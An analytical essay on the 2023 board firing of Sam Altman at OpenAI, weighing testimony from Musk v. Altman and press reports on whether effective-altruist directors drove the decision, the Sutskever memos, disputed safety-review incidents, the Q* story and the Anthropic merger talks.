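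Inexperience may have affected the decision to fire Altman by leading the directors to misjudge what would follow. They expected Murati to keep the company running, and Sutskever expected little reaction from the staff. If they had foreseen that nearly every employee would threaten to leave, they might have settled for Toner's targets and a review in 12 months.

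## Whether the firing depended on the EA-tied directors

The testimony and reporting now available suggest that neither Toner nor McCauley started the effort to fire Altman, which is evidence against the claim that effective altruists staged it. Sutskever seems to have had the idea first, and he got most of his evidence from Murati. But he could not have removed Altman without Toner's and McCauley's votes, so a weaker version of the claim is still possible. Perhaps someone else wanted Altman gone, but only directors with Toner's and McCauley's beliefs would have agreed.

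### Who began it

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for "at least a year" before the vote. When OpenAI's lawyer asked how long he had been planning it, he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Bloomberg Government reported that he gave a similar account at the trial in May 2026.

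Toner's account is consistent with Sutskever's. She testified that a starting point was Sutskever's decision to bring his concerns to her side of the board (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Toner has an interest in not looking like the instigator, especially since Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, called her "one of the ringleaders". Sutskever had no such reason to take the blame. He regretted his vote, still owned OpenAI shares and could have said that Toner talked him into it. OpenAI's lawyer gave him a chance to say so by asking a series of questions about Toner, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, but he didn't.

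One of Sutskever's grievances was about his own job. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Keach Hagey's reporting for The Wall Street Journal, Altman promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. The company lost months to the confusion, and Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. This grievance has no obvious connection to effective altruism. Pachocki later resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal.

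Murati may have started complaining about Altman before anyone on the board did. Field writes that, by some accounts, she "more or less started the internal conversation" about him. She told directors that Brockman, who was supposed to report to her, went straight to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. According to Hagey, after she raised such problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board.

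Toner and McCauley had doubts of their own. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that McCauley had written to fellow directors that the board "should be increasing its level of scrutiny", and that both women took Sutskever's material as confirmation of what they already believed. Their worries about advanced AI may have helped make them receptive to him. But wanting closer scrutiny did not necessarily mean wanting Altman dismissed, and by Hao's account, Toner suggested giving him targets and a year to meet them, which Sutskever thought would be useless.

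### The Sutskever memos

Sutskever had already discussed Altman with the independent directors when one of them asked whether he had screenshots. He thought it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo" but said all three might have asked together. If it was D'Angelo, the request for evidence came from a director with no documented role in effective altruism.

He wrote two memos, one about Altman and one about Brockman. The memo about Altman was 52 pages long and became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. Musk's lawyers had not received the other one when they questioned him. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memos, describe about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text, including pictures taken with a phone, apparently to avoid using company devices. The 70 pages probably cover both memos, which would make the one about Brockman a little under 20 pages.

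Sutskever begins his memo about Altman by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever had seen some of this himself. He testified that Altman told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". For much of the rest he relied on Murati, and he said, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." She supplied most or all of the screenshots and probably saw the finished document.

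Sutskever hardly checked what Murati told him. In one section, he accuses Altman of misreporting what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, had said about a safety review, but he never spoke to Kwon. In another, he accuses Altman of retaliating against Murati for her feedback, but he did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Altman and Murati. In a third, he accuses Altman of setting Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other, again on Murati's word alone.

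The directors may also have thought they had more independent support than they did. Toner recalled two executives coming forward. If they were Sutskever and Murati, as seems likely, their agreement was little better evidence than one person's account, because much of what Sutskever presented came from Murati.

That doesn't make Murati's information false. Screenshots can show what someone wrote no matter who supplies them, and Murati told The New Yorker, "Everything I shared was accurate, and I stand behind all of it." The directors also had complaints that did not depend on her, such as Altman's silence about ChatGPT's launch and the startup fund. But even Farrow and Marantz, whose investigation was critical of Altman, found no single decisive document. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the material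 Sutskever and Dario Amodei had separately compiled: "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

One passage in the memo is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that Sutskever was working on behalf of effective altruists or their friends. Before leaving to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He testified that, as far as he understood them, they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright.

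### Four votes out of six

Field reports that on 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document that ended Altman's employment. The board had six members, so a majority required four votes, and Toner and McCauley had only two. If any of the four signers had refused, Altman would have kept his job.

At the beginning of 2023 the board had nine members, and dismissing a chief executive would have taken five votes. Hoffman and Zilis left in March, which reduced the board to seven members and the votes needed to four. Hurd left in the summer, while running for the Republican presidential nomination. His departure removed a likely supporter of Altman, but a majority of the remaining six members was still four votes.

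The table assumes that a decision needed a majority of the directors in office and that each of the four who signed in November would have voted the same way on a different board.

| Board | Majority | Votes to remove Altman | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nine directors, early 2023 | 5 | 4 | Altman stays |
| Eight, after one departure | 5 | 4 | Altman stays |
| Seven, after two departures | 4 | 4 | Altman goes |
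| Six, in November 2023 | 4 | 4 | Altman goes |
| Five, with Toner's seat empty | 3 | 3 | Altman goes |
| Six, with an Altman ally in Toner's seat | 4 | 3 | Altman stays |
| Four, with Toner's and McCauley's seats empty | 3 | 2 | Altman stays |

The four directors who fired Altman therefore had a majority from March, but did not use it for almost eight months. If Toner and McCauley had been waiting for a chance to act on their beliefs about AI, they could have done so at any point in those months, provided they could persuade Sutskever and D'Angelo. The delay is easier to explain if they acted only after Sutskever approached them.

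The nine-member count depends on how the three departed directors would have voted. Mowshowitz counts all three as loyal to Altman, along with Altman himself and Brockman. Zilis's vote is doubtful because she later testified to serious concerns about Altman's conduct. She could have been the fifth vote to fire him. But when the board fired him, she sent him a friendly message, quoted by Robertson and colleagues: "I care about you as a person first and foremost." She also wrote that she had no idea what was going on, so she can't have been reacting to the evidence in the memos.

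Altman could have protected himself by filling two of the empty seats with allies, since four votes would not have been a majority of eight. One new ally would not have been enough. But after the second departure, he, Brockman and Hurd were only three of seven directors, and they needed another director's support to elect anyone. The board had at some point considered Bret Taylor, who became its chair after the crisis, and McCauley testified that she had worried he would be too deferential to Altman. Her doubts about one candidate could therefore have mattered a good deal, although the reports don't show that she blocked his appointment.

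### The dispute over Toner's paper

Altman also tried to change the board by removing Toner. Her October 2023 paper comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gave him an opportunity, and Sutskever disliked the paper too. Sutskever and Altman discussed whether to ask her to leave the board, and Sutskever said at least once that he supported this.

Toner still counted as one of the six directors, so removing her against her will would have taken four votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have made three. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, Altman misreported to Sutskever what McCauley thought of Toner. McCauley's vote would have been the fourth, which may be why Altman cited her in particular.

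Mowshowitz thinks this alone was enough to justify firing Altman. A board can hardly function if its chief executive invents one director's opinion to get rid of another. Altman's defenders could answer that he misunderstood something McCauley had said, and his general explanation at the trial was miscommunication. But he could easily have avoided such a misunderstanding by asking McCauley to speak to Sutskever herself.

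Sutskever's support for removing Toner is strange if he was already counting votes against Altman. Without her, he could still have won three votes to two, but only if both D'Angelo and McCauley joined him. If Altman had then filled her seat with someone friendly to him, Sutskever would have lost. The simplest explanation is that Sutskever did not yet think of Toner as an ally when he supported removing her. That would also fit his testimony that he had rarely dealt with her before they discussed Altman.

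### Self-protection as a motive

The dispute suggests that Toner may have voted to fire Altman to stop him from forcing her out, a less flattering motive than her beliefs about AI or her distrust of him. The timing allows for this, since Altman was working against her in October and she signed his dismissal in mid-November.

Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal when he tried to push her off the board. Only she and her colleagues have vouched for that sequence, but Sutskever testified that he had wanted Altman out since at least late 2022, which gives it some support. Self-protection also doesn't explain the other votes well, because nobody is known to have threatened D'Angelo's or McCauley's seat. Altman had apparently attributed to McCauley something she hadn't said, which gave her a different reason to be angry.

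Toner's motives are nearly impossible to separate. If Altman lied about McCauley, he both threatened Toner's position and gave her a legitimate reason to distrust him. A director with an unusually strong sense of duty would have voted to remove him, and so would one who only wanted to keep her seat.

Sutskever may have had more at stake personally. He had the rivalry with Pachocki, and Bloomberg News reported during the crisis that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role at OpenAI in October. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, summarises Hagey's account as a story of power struggles, which is probably fairer to Sutskever's part in it than to McCauley's. But Sutskever also had a strong financial reason to leave Altman alone, because he held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations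 from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. If he had cared mainly about his own interests, he would have thought hard before risking that much money over a demotion.

Effective altruism could also have contributed to the firing because Altman feared its influence. The Wall Street Journal reported that he thought people influenced by the movement had taken over the board. If that was why he went after Toner, his fear led him to give the directors one of their best reasons to dismiss him. This motive is speculative, though, and he had a more ordinary reason to object to Toner, who had praised a competitor.

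### What a decisive vote can prove

The firing could not have happened without the votes of Toner and McCauley, but it also needed D'Angelo's. A director's vote can be necessary without the director's affiliations being the cause. To show that effective altruism caused the firing, one would have to show that Toner's and McCauley's beliefs decided their votes, and that other directors with the same information would have voted differently.

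There is some evidence that other directors would have kept Altman. Reid Hoffman, who had left the board in March, made calls after the firing to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence. "We were looking for embezzlement, or sexual harassment, and I just found nothing," he told The New Yorker. Hoffman suggested to Nadella that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". He had not seen the memos, but he evidently required much stronger grounds for dismissal than the four directors did. Sue Yoon, another former director, thought Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" and believed his own changing sales pitches. A director with that opinion might have kept him in his job under closer supervision.

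A board with two typical Silicon Valley investors in place of Toner and McCauley would probably have kept Altman in November 2023. But such investors would differ from the two women in more than their views on effective altruism. They would also be more likely to have business with Altman, to admire founders and to think a director should protect OpenAI's value. D'Angelo had spent his career in Silicon Valley and still voted to dismiss Altman. He had no stake in OpenAI, and his vote suggests that independence and access to the evidence could be enough to lead a director to vote for dismissal, without any link to effective altruism.

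Sutskever's views make it even harder to isolate the influence of effective altruism. According to The New Yorker, he told another director that he did not think Altman was the right person to have "his finger on the button". Toner or McCauley might have said the same. If all four directors who fired Altman thought OpenAI's chief executive would have power over an extraordinarily dangerous technology, they could have tolerated less dishonesty from him as a result. That belief would then be a cause of the firing, but Sutskever had reached it through his own research career, and OpenAI had written much the same concern into its Charter.

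D'Angelo's testimony would be especially useful because he is the only independent director without EA ties and has said the least about his reasons. Heath does not name him among the witnesses whose partial depositions the court unsealed in January 2026. Field describes text messages in which Altman said D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration" for Altman's return, and D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman came back. His willingness to work with Altman again so soon may mean that he was much less certain about the dismissal than Sutskever was, or only that he thought one of the old directors should stay.

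The independent directors' messages to each other from before Sutskever approached them would be better evidence than anyone's recollections. If Toner and McCauley were already discussing how to remove Altman because he was developing AI too quickly, or taking advice from people in the EA movement about removing him, the EA-coup reading would be much stronger. If they were asking for better information and considering ways to keep him, that reading would be hard to defend. The date of Sutskever's first conversation with Toner would also show whether he approached her before or after Altman tried to push her out.

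## Whether the dispute was about safety or honesty

If the four directors who dismissed Altman thought he was building something dangerous, their opinions about AI risk probably explain the firing. Those opinions explain much less if the directors thought he was lying to them, since they could have agreed on that without agreeing about AI. The two concerns are hard to separate because some of the false statements the directors attributed to him were about safety reviews.

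### What people said that week

That weekend, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Shear, the second interim chief executive, both denied that safety was the reason for the firing. Shear said more narrowly that the board had not acted "over any specific disagreement on safety". Neither had taken part in the directors' discussions.

Journalists' sources, however, suggested that the dispute was about safety. The blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), which collected the week's coverage, quotes a report in The Information that the firing "followed internal arguments among employees" about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Kara Swisher's sources said the company's developer conference in early November was when Altman pushed "too far, too fast". The journalist David Goldman wrote that the directors had feared OpenAI was making "the technological equivalent of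 a nuclear bomb".

OpenAI employees did argue about safety before the firing. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, emailed board members that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". Leike said the company put products and revenue first, AI capabilities second and safety third, according to Farrow and Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker. A former employee told them that Sutskever had also grown much more worried, and had warned a staff meeting that within a few years almost everyone at OpenAI would need to work on safety. The Information reported that the firing "followed" arguments among employees about safety, but that doesn't show the arguments caused it, and the board could have fired Altman for another reason.

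Sutskever reportedly gave staff a different explanation. The journalist Kali Hays reported that week, in an article that *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* also quotes, that Sutskever had passed on two examples from the board. Altman was said to have given two people the same project and to have told two directors different things about a member of staff. One of Hays's sources said employees found these reasons baffling. But both are complaints about honesty, and they resemble the later testimony about Altman's promises to Sutskever and Pachocki and about the opinion about Toner that he attributed to McCauley. The directors therefore seem not to have invented the complaint afterwards, even if they explained it badly.

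People who say the firing "was about safety" may mean that worry about AI risk contributed to the decision, that the directors thought a particular product was too dangerous, or that effective altruist doctrine obliged them to act. Any of these could be true without the others. Shear's denial of a "specific disagreement" over safety seems to rule out a dispute about a product, but the directors may still have distrusted Altman and worried more about this because of what he was building.

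Shear's denial still looks accurate in that narrow sense. Lightcap's broader denial looks less accurate, because the directors had received complaints about how Altman handled safety reviews. But Lightcap also blamed a "breakdown in communication", which was closer to the directors' later account.

### The Q* story

On 22 November, just after Altman had secured his return, Reuters published the most dramatic version of the safety explanation. It reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two people familiar with the matter described the letter and the discovery as key developments before the firing. The project, called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), reportedly involved a system that could do mathematics at the level of schoolchildren.

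Alex Heath of The Verge soon reported that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the board had never received such a letter and research progress had played no part in the firing. The writer Nick Heer pointed out that Reuters had two sources and Heath had one. He added that the story could be true even if the researchers were wrong about the discovery, as long as the directors had received a warning and acted on it.

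The evidence since then favours Heath's source. Toner's sworn list of reasons, which Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes, adds Altman's "manipulation of board processes" to her familiar complaints but includes no discovery or dangerous product. Published accounts of Sutskever's memos don't describe either, and nobody is known to have produced the letter.

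Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, so the board should not have needed a letter from his staff to learn of a major breakthrough. Q* may have excited or alarmed researchers, and they may have written to someone about it, but there is no good evidence that Q* led to the firing.

### What Altman said about safety reviews

The documented incidents are less dramatic and concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Microsoft wrote in a statement on its safety policies for the British government that the two companies had established the DSB's procedures in 2021 and had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The DSB was supposed to review any model that reached those levels before its first release, and again before certain later uses.

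In December 2022, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved a variety of features in the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and, by Farrow and Marantz's account, learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. Altman's assurance may have been true of other features, but it was wrong about the two a director would most want to know about.

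As McCauley left that meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing the required review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. "It just was kind of completely ignored," Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the same release at the trial in May 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news report on the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.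 (Microsoft later listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review, which could be true if the review came after the test.)

The decision to skip the review was therefore Microsoft's. The complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell the directors about it, not that he released an unreviewed model himself. The omission was serious because the directors were about to oversee the wider release of the same model and would have wanted to know that OpenAI's largest investor had already ignored the procedure.

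The best-documented incident took place in 2023, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Altman apparently told Murati that the new model did not need the DSB's approval, and cited Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon about this on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She testified that what Kwon and Altman had told her "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). According to TokenFeed's summary of her testimony, *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*, she then made sure that the model went through the DSB anyway.

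An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". If Murati did get the model reviewed, the practical consequences were small. Kwon's message is also consistent with an innocent mistake, because "that impression" could refer to something Altman had misheard or misremembered. Still, Altman had given his chief technology officer a false reason to skip a safety check, and he could have found out it was false as she did, by sending one message.

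Sutskever put the exchange in his memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him about it in October 2025, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported that. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said. "But I knew it through secondhand knowledge."

His admission weakens the memo more than it weakens the accusation. In the memo, he confidently told the directors that Altman had lied, though he had not found out what eventually happened to the model. But Murati had first-hand knowledge and has since confirmed the main point under oath.

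Later accounts have confused the incidents. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports McCauley as saying that Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". That appears to combine the 2023 exchange with the Indian test of a different model a year earlier. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked Schizer, the expert on nonprofit boards, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. That assumption is false if Murati's account is right.

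### Why dishonesty might itself be a safety problem

None of these incidents is known to have hurt anyone. Campbell testified that the model used in India was not a huge risk in itself. She was worried about the precedent, because OpenAI needed habits people could rely on "as the technology gets more powerful".

The directors made a related argument about honesty. OpenAI had promised to put safety ahead of profit, and it was their job to see that it did. They could not examine the models themselves, and there was no simple test result they could look up. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The part-time directors therefore had to rely on insiders to tell them which checks had been done, how thorough they were and what the results were.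 Much of that information came from Altman. If his statements about reviews were unreliable, the directors could not tell a properly checked release from a rushed one.

According to TechCrunch, McCauley said in her deposition that the board's mandate was to oversee the company, and that its main way of doing so "was being called into question". Sutskever went further in his memos, writing that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

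On this view, the safety and honesty explanations are partly compatible. A director could truthfully say both that the board fired Altman over his candour and that his candour mattered because of safety. This would also explain why Sutskever defended the firing to staff as the board's duty to its mission while Shear denied a specific disagreement on safety.

The argument is strong when the statement in question concerns a safety review and much weaker for some of the other complaints. Altman's conflicting promises to Sutskever and Pachocki may have made OpenAI a miserable place to work, but connecting them to an unsafe model takes several more steps. If every broken promise counts as a threat to safety, the argument could justify removing almost any difficult manager at an AI company.

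Each discrepancy came to light because someone doubted what Altman had said or volunteered what he had left out. Toner got an accurate answer by asking for documents, Murati got one by asking Kwon, and an employee told McCauley about India. Altman's defenders could also say that these cases show the checks worked. But the directors could not know how many of his other statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and a board that meets every few months cannot check everything its chief executive tells it.

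The directors could, however, have asked the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to report to them directly. If the DSB's members were candid, that would have dealt with much of the problem without removing Altman. The argument that doubts about Altman's honesty were also a safety concern therefore gives the directors a good reason to act, but it does not show that they had to dismiss him.

### What an ordinary board would have done

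The directors' objections are not evidence of an ideology if a board with no opinion about AI risk would have objected to the same conduct.

Schizer testified that a nonprofit's directors could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. "What matters is the process issue," he said. OpenAI's lawyer tried to discredit him by establishing that he knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to judge a board's responsibilities. The exchange may have helped the directors by showing that someone could condemn the conduct without any view on whether AI might end civilisation. But Schizer's answer assumed Molo's version of the facts, and the actual GPT-4 Turbo incident was milder.

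The comparison is easier with a company whose products can obviously hurt people, such as an aircraft maker. Suppose its head falsely told the directors that engineers had approved two new systems, and didn't mention that a partner had flown an unapproved aircraft. Suppose he later falsely told the chief engineer that the lawyers had waived another inspection. Even directors with no particular philosophy would demand an explanation. They would probably open an investigation, hear his side and insist on seeing the engineers' reports themselves.

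It is much less certain that they would fire him. Nobody had been hurt, the last inspection had gone ahead after all, and in OpenAI's case the company had become enormously valuable under Altman. Many ordinary boards would have given him a severe warning instead.

In December 2022, Toner and McCauley learned about GPT-4's unapproved features and the Indian release, but the board did not dismiss Altman until November 2023. McCauley's recorded response was to urge closer scrutiny. If the two directors had thought a missed safety review was enough to dismiss him, they would presumably have started pressing for it then, and there is no sign that they did. By the following autumn, they also had Sutskever's and Murati's complaints, the startup fund and the dispute over Toner's seat to consider. The safety incidents seem to have mattered mainly because they added to the directors' reasons not to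 believe Altman.

Worry about AI may have made that list seem long enough to act on, since McCauley thought the stakes were about to rise. An ordinary board with the same evidence and doubts might have decided it could wait another year. In that limited sense, concern about safety probably contributed to the firing, even if the directors didn't think any existing model was dangerous.

### Whether effective altruism required it

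None of the directors has said that effective altruism obliged them to act, and they did not need the movement for their reasons, because OpenAI's Charter already gave them a duty to humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman himself testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. McCauley's objection to a single chief executive making decisions on which the public good depends is very similar.

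Effective altruists are also supposed to compare the likely consequences of their choices, and such a comparison did not clearly favour firing Altman. Campbell, for example, worried about AI safety but signed the employees' letter calling for his return. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

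Campbell chose after the firing, when OpenAI was already close to collapse. But a committed effective altruist who had foreseen that danger could have voted against the firing for the same reason.

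## What the Anthropic merger talks show

Since late 2025, people who think effective altruists were behind the firing have relied heavily on the directors' talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Within about two days of dismissing Altman, the directors discussed the merger and the possibility of Anthropic's leaders running the combined company. Toner had praised Anthropic in print a month earlier, and Anthropic's president was married to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Toner worked there. To people already suspicious of Toner, the proposed merger looked like the purpose of the firing.

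The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* broke the news of the approach while Altman was still out of a job. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, explained that the directors were trying to persuade Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to replace Altman, and that the idea "didn't get very far". The talks were already public knowledge by 2025, when people learned how one of the directors remembered them.

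### Two accounts of the same call

Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer in October 2025 that he had heard about the proposal from Toner, on a call with the other directors on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. Anthropic would merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". A second call followed, with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever remembered them as excited about the idea but worried about practical obstacles, which soon ended the discussions. He did not know what the obstacles were. (Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* guesses that they had to do with the two companies' complicated agreements with investors.)

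Sutskever said he had been "very unhappy" about the proposal and, when asked why, said only that he hadn't wanted a merger. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but could not say for certain that anyone had argued for the proposal.

After the deposition became public, Toner wrote online that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," according to Marketing AI Institute. She also disputed Sutskever's recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

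Sutskever and Toner hardly disagree about who initiated contact. Sutskever had testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute nonetheless reported that he had identified her as suggesting the merger, and people who read only such summaries would have thought the case against her stronger than it was. Toner didn't say in her post who had arranged the call. In 2023, The Decoder had described OpenAI's board as "knocking on Anthropic's door", which suggests that the directors approached Anthropic first but doesn't identify which of them did so.

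Toner and Sutskever disagree about who supported the merger, but Toner's testimony narrows the disagreement. The jury in Musk v. Altman heard in May 2026 that the directors had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner called this "an option worth considering" when all the alternatives were difficult too. Sutskever disliked the idea so much that he might easily have mistaken a willingness to consider it for support. He may also have been right that nobody on the board was keener on it than Toner.

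Sutskever's own description had softened when he appeared in court a few days later. He was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company, he said, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was recalling a very short discussion from a chaotic weekend two and a half years earlier, and he still owned OpenAI shares, by then worth about $7 billion.

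Sutskever also testified that none of the other directors had been against the merger. If so, D'Angelo, who had no documented role in effective altruism, was at least open to it. This suggests that a director did not need ties to the movement to consider merging with Anthropic.

### "Consistent with the mission"

Toner's critics often cite the merger talks alongside her remark that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. She was contradicting executives who had argued that it would not be, to get Altman back. Making that remark is different from wanting the company to collapse, and in the December 2023 interview that Robison covered, she said the firing was meant to strengthen OpenAI.

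However, the remark does not seem to have been a slip. Murati formed a similar impression of the directors that weekend. According to Field, she texted Altman that they didn't care if everyone quit and that they wanted to prevent his "hand on agi". Murati was by then working for Altman's return and may have exaggerated. But she had just spent hours with the directors, and her text suggests that they would have accepted enormous damage to OpenAI to keep him out.

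What Toner said would sound fanatical from a director at most companies, but OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. When OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

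OpenAI's leaders had thus accepted, at least on paper, that the mission might one day require the company to step aside. Neither Toner nor McCauley was on the board yet. McCauley joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice, and Toner almost three years later. People close to effective altruism could still have influenced the promise, since Karnofsky was a director and Dario Amodei a senior researcher at OpenAI when it was made.

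The Charter's promise does not fully justify either the merger talks or Toner's remark. Nobody had shown that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI or likely to build AGI within two years, so the Charter did not oblige the directors to offer it anything. The promise also describes an orderly decision to help a safer project, not a collapse. If OpenAI had collapsed that weekend, most of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft, which had made no such promise.

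Toner could defend the remark better by citing the Charter's more general duty to humanity. If the directors believed nobody could trust Altman with AGI, they might reasonably have concluded that an OpenAI under his control was worse for the world than no OpenAI. Sutskever did not think the situation was nearly that bad. "I didn't want it to be destroyed," he said at the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

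### How OpenAI's lawyer used the connections

Sarah Eddy, the lawyer who questioned Sutskever for OpenAI, raised both the merger and the remark. She first asked how well he knew Toner and McCauley, where they lived, whether they came to board meetings in person and whether he considered them experts in AI safety. These questions seemed designed to make them look like part-time outsiders.

Eddy then asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, whether he was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether Daniela and Dario Amodei were siblings who both worked at Anthropic. Sutskever agreed to most of this. Eddy went straight on to Toner's paper praising Anthropic and Toner's remark about the mission. She asked about the merger later, after a long series of questions about Sutskever's memo.

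She never stated a conclusion, but readers can easily infer one. Toner was connected to a competitor and had praised it in public. She then helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI's destruction might be acceptable, and considered giving the competitor control.

That is an accusation of divided loyalty, and it hardly depends on Toner's philosophy. Eddy could have asked much the same questions about a director whose former boss had married an executive at Google. She did not mention effective altruism in this part of the deposition.

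The family connection adds little to the accusation. Toner had left Open Philanthropy about two years before Anthropic was founded, and Karnofsky's marriage gave Toner no obvious interest in Anthropic's success. Eddy did not ask whether Toner had a financial stake in Anthropic, and did not mention the more relevant fact that Karnofsky had reportedly invited Toner to join OpenAI's board. Toner's paper is better evidence, because it shows that she thought well of Anthropic just before the firing.

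Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, kept objecting that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time. Eddy answered that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant to the case.

The jury seems to have heard a good deal about Anthropic and little or nothing about effective altruism. Reuters, The Mendocino Voice and Robertson and colleagues do not mention the movement in their reports of the directors' testimony. Reporters leave out most of what witnesses say, so somebody may have mentioned it in passing, but they are very unlikely to have omitted it if OpenAI had made it a main line of defence. The closest they come is the phrase "evil coup", which McCauley attributed to Altman and Brockman without saying whom they blamed.

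OpenAI probably had little to gain from bringing up effective altruism. Musk was accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission, so arguing that its former directors had taken that mission too seriously would not have helped OpenAI. Its lawyers could do more damage to the directors by showing that they had acted hastily and then considered a merger with a rival.

### A plan or an emergency

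The merger talks would be strong evidence that the firing was an EA coup if the directors had arranged them before they fired Altman. They are much weaker evidence if the directors turned to Anthropic only because their first plan had failed.

The directors' first plan was to make Murati interim chief executive. She had no known connection to Anthropic and worked closely with Microsoft, so appointing her would have been an odd first step towards handing OpenAI to Anthropic. The directors also negotiated with Altman during the weekend. In the texts that Field describes, he asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Directors who had removed him for Anthropic's sake would be unlikely to have discussed his return, unless they were only playing for time.

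By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman, and the directors needed someone else. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* says Toner testified that they discussed the merger on a late-night call, when OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. But it is an AI-generated summary of a news report, so it is poor evidence for the exact order of events. Sutskever wasn't sure of the day, first saying Saturday and then Saturday or Sunday. If the proposal came early on Saturday, before Murati had turned against the decision, it would be harder to explain as a last resort.

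The way the talks ended is better evidence that nobody had planned them. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles as soon as they spoke to the directors, and the talks ended almost immediately. If the two sides had been secretly preparing a merger, they would presumably have dealt with those obstacles, or at least known about them, before the board fired Altman.

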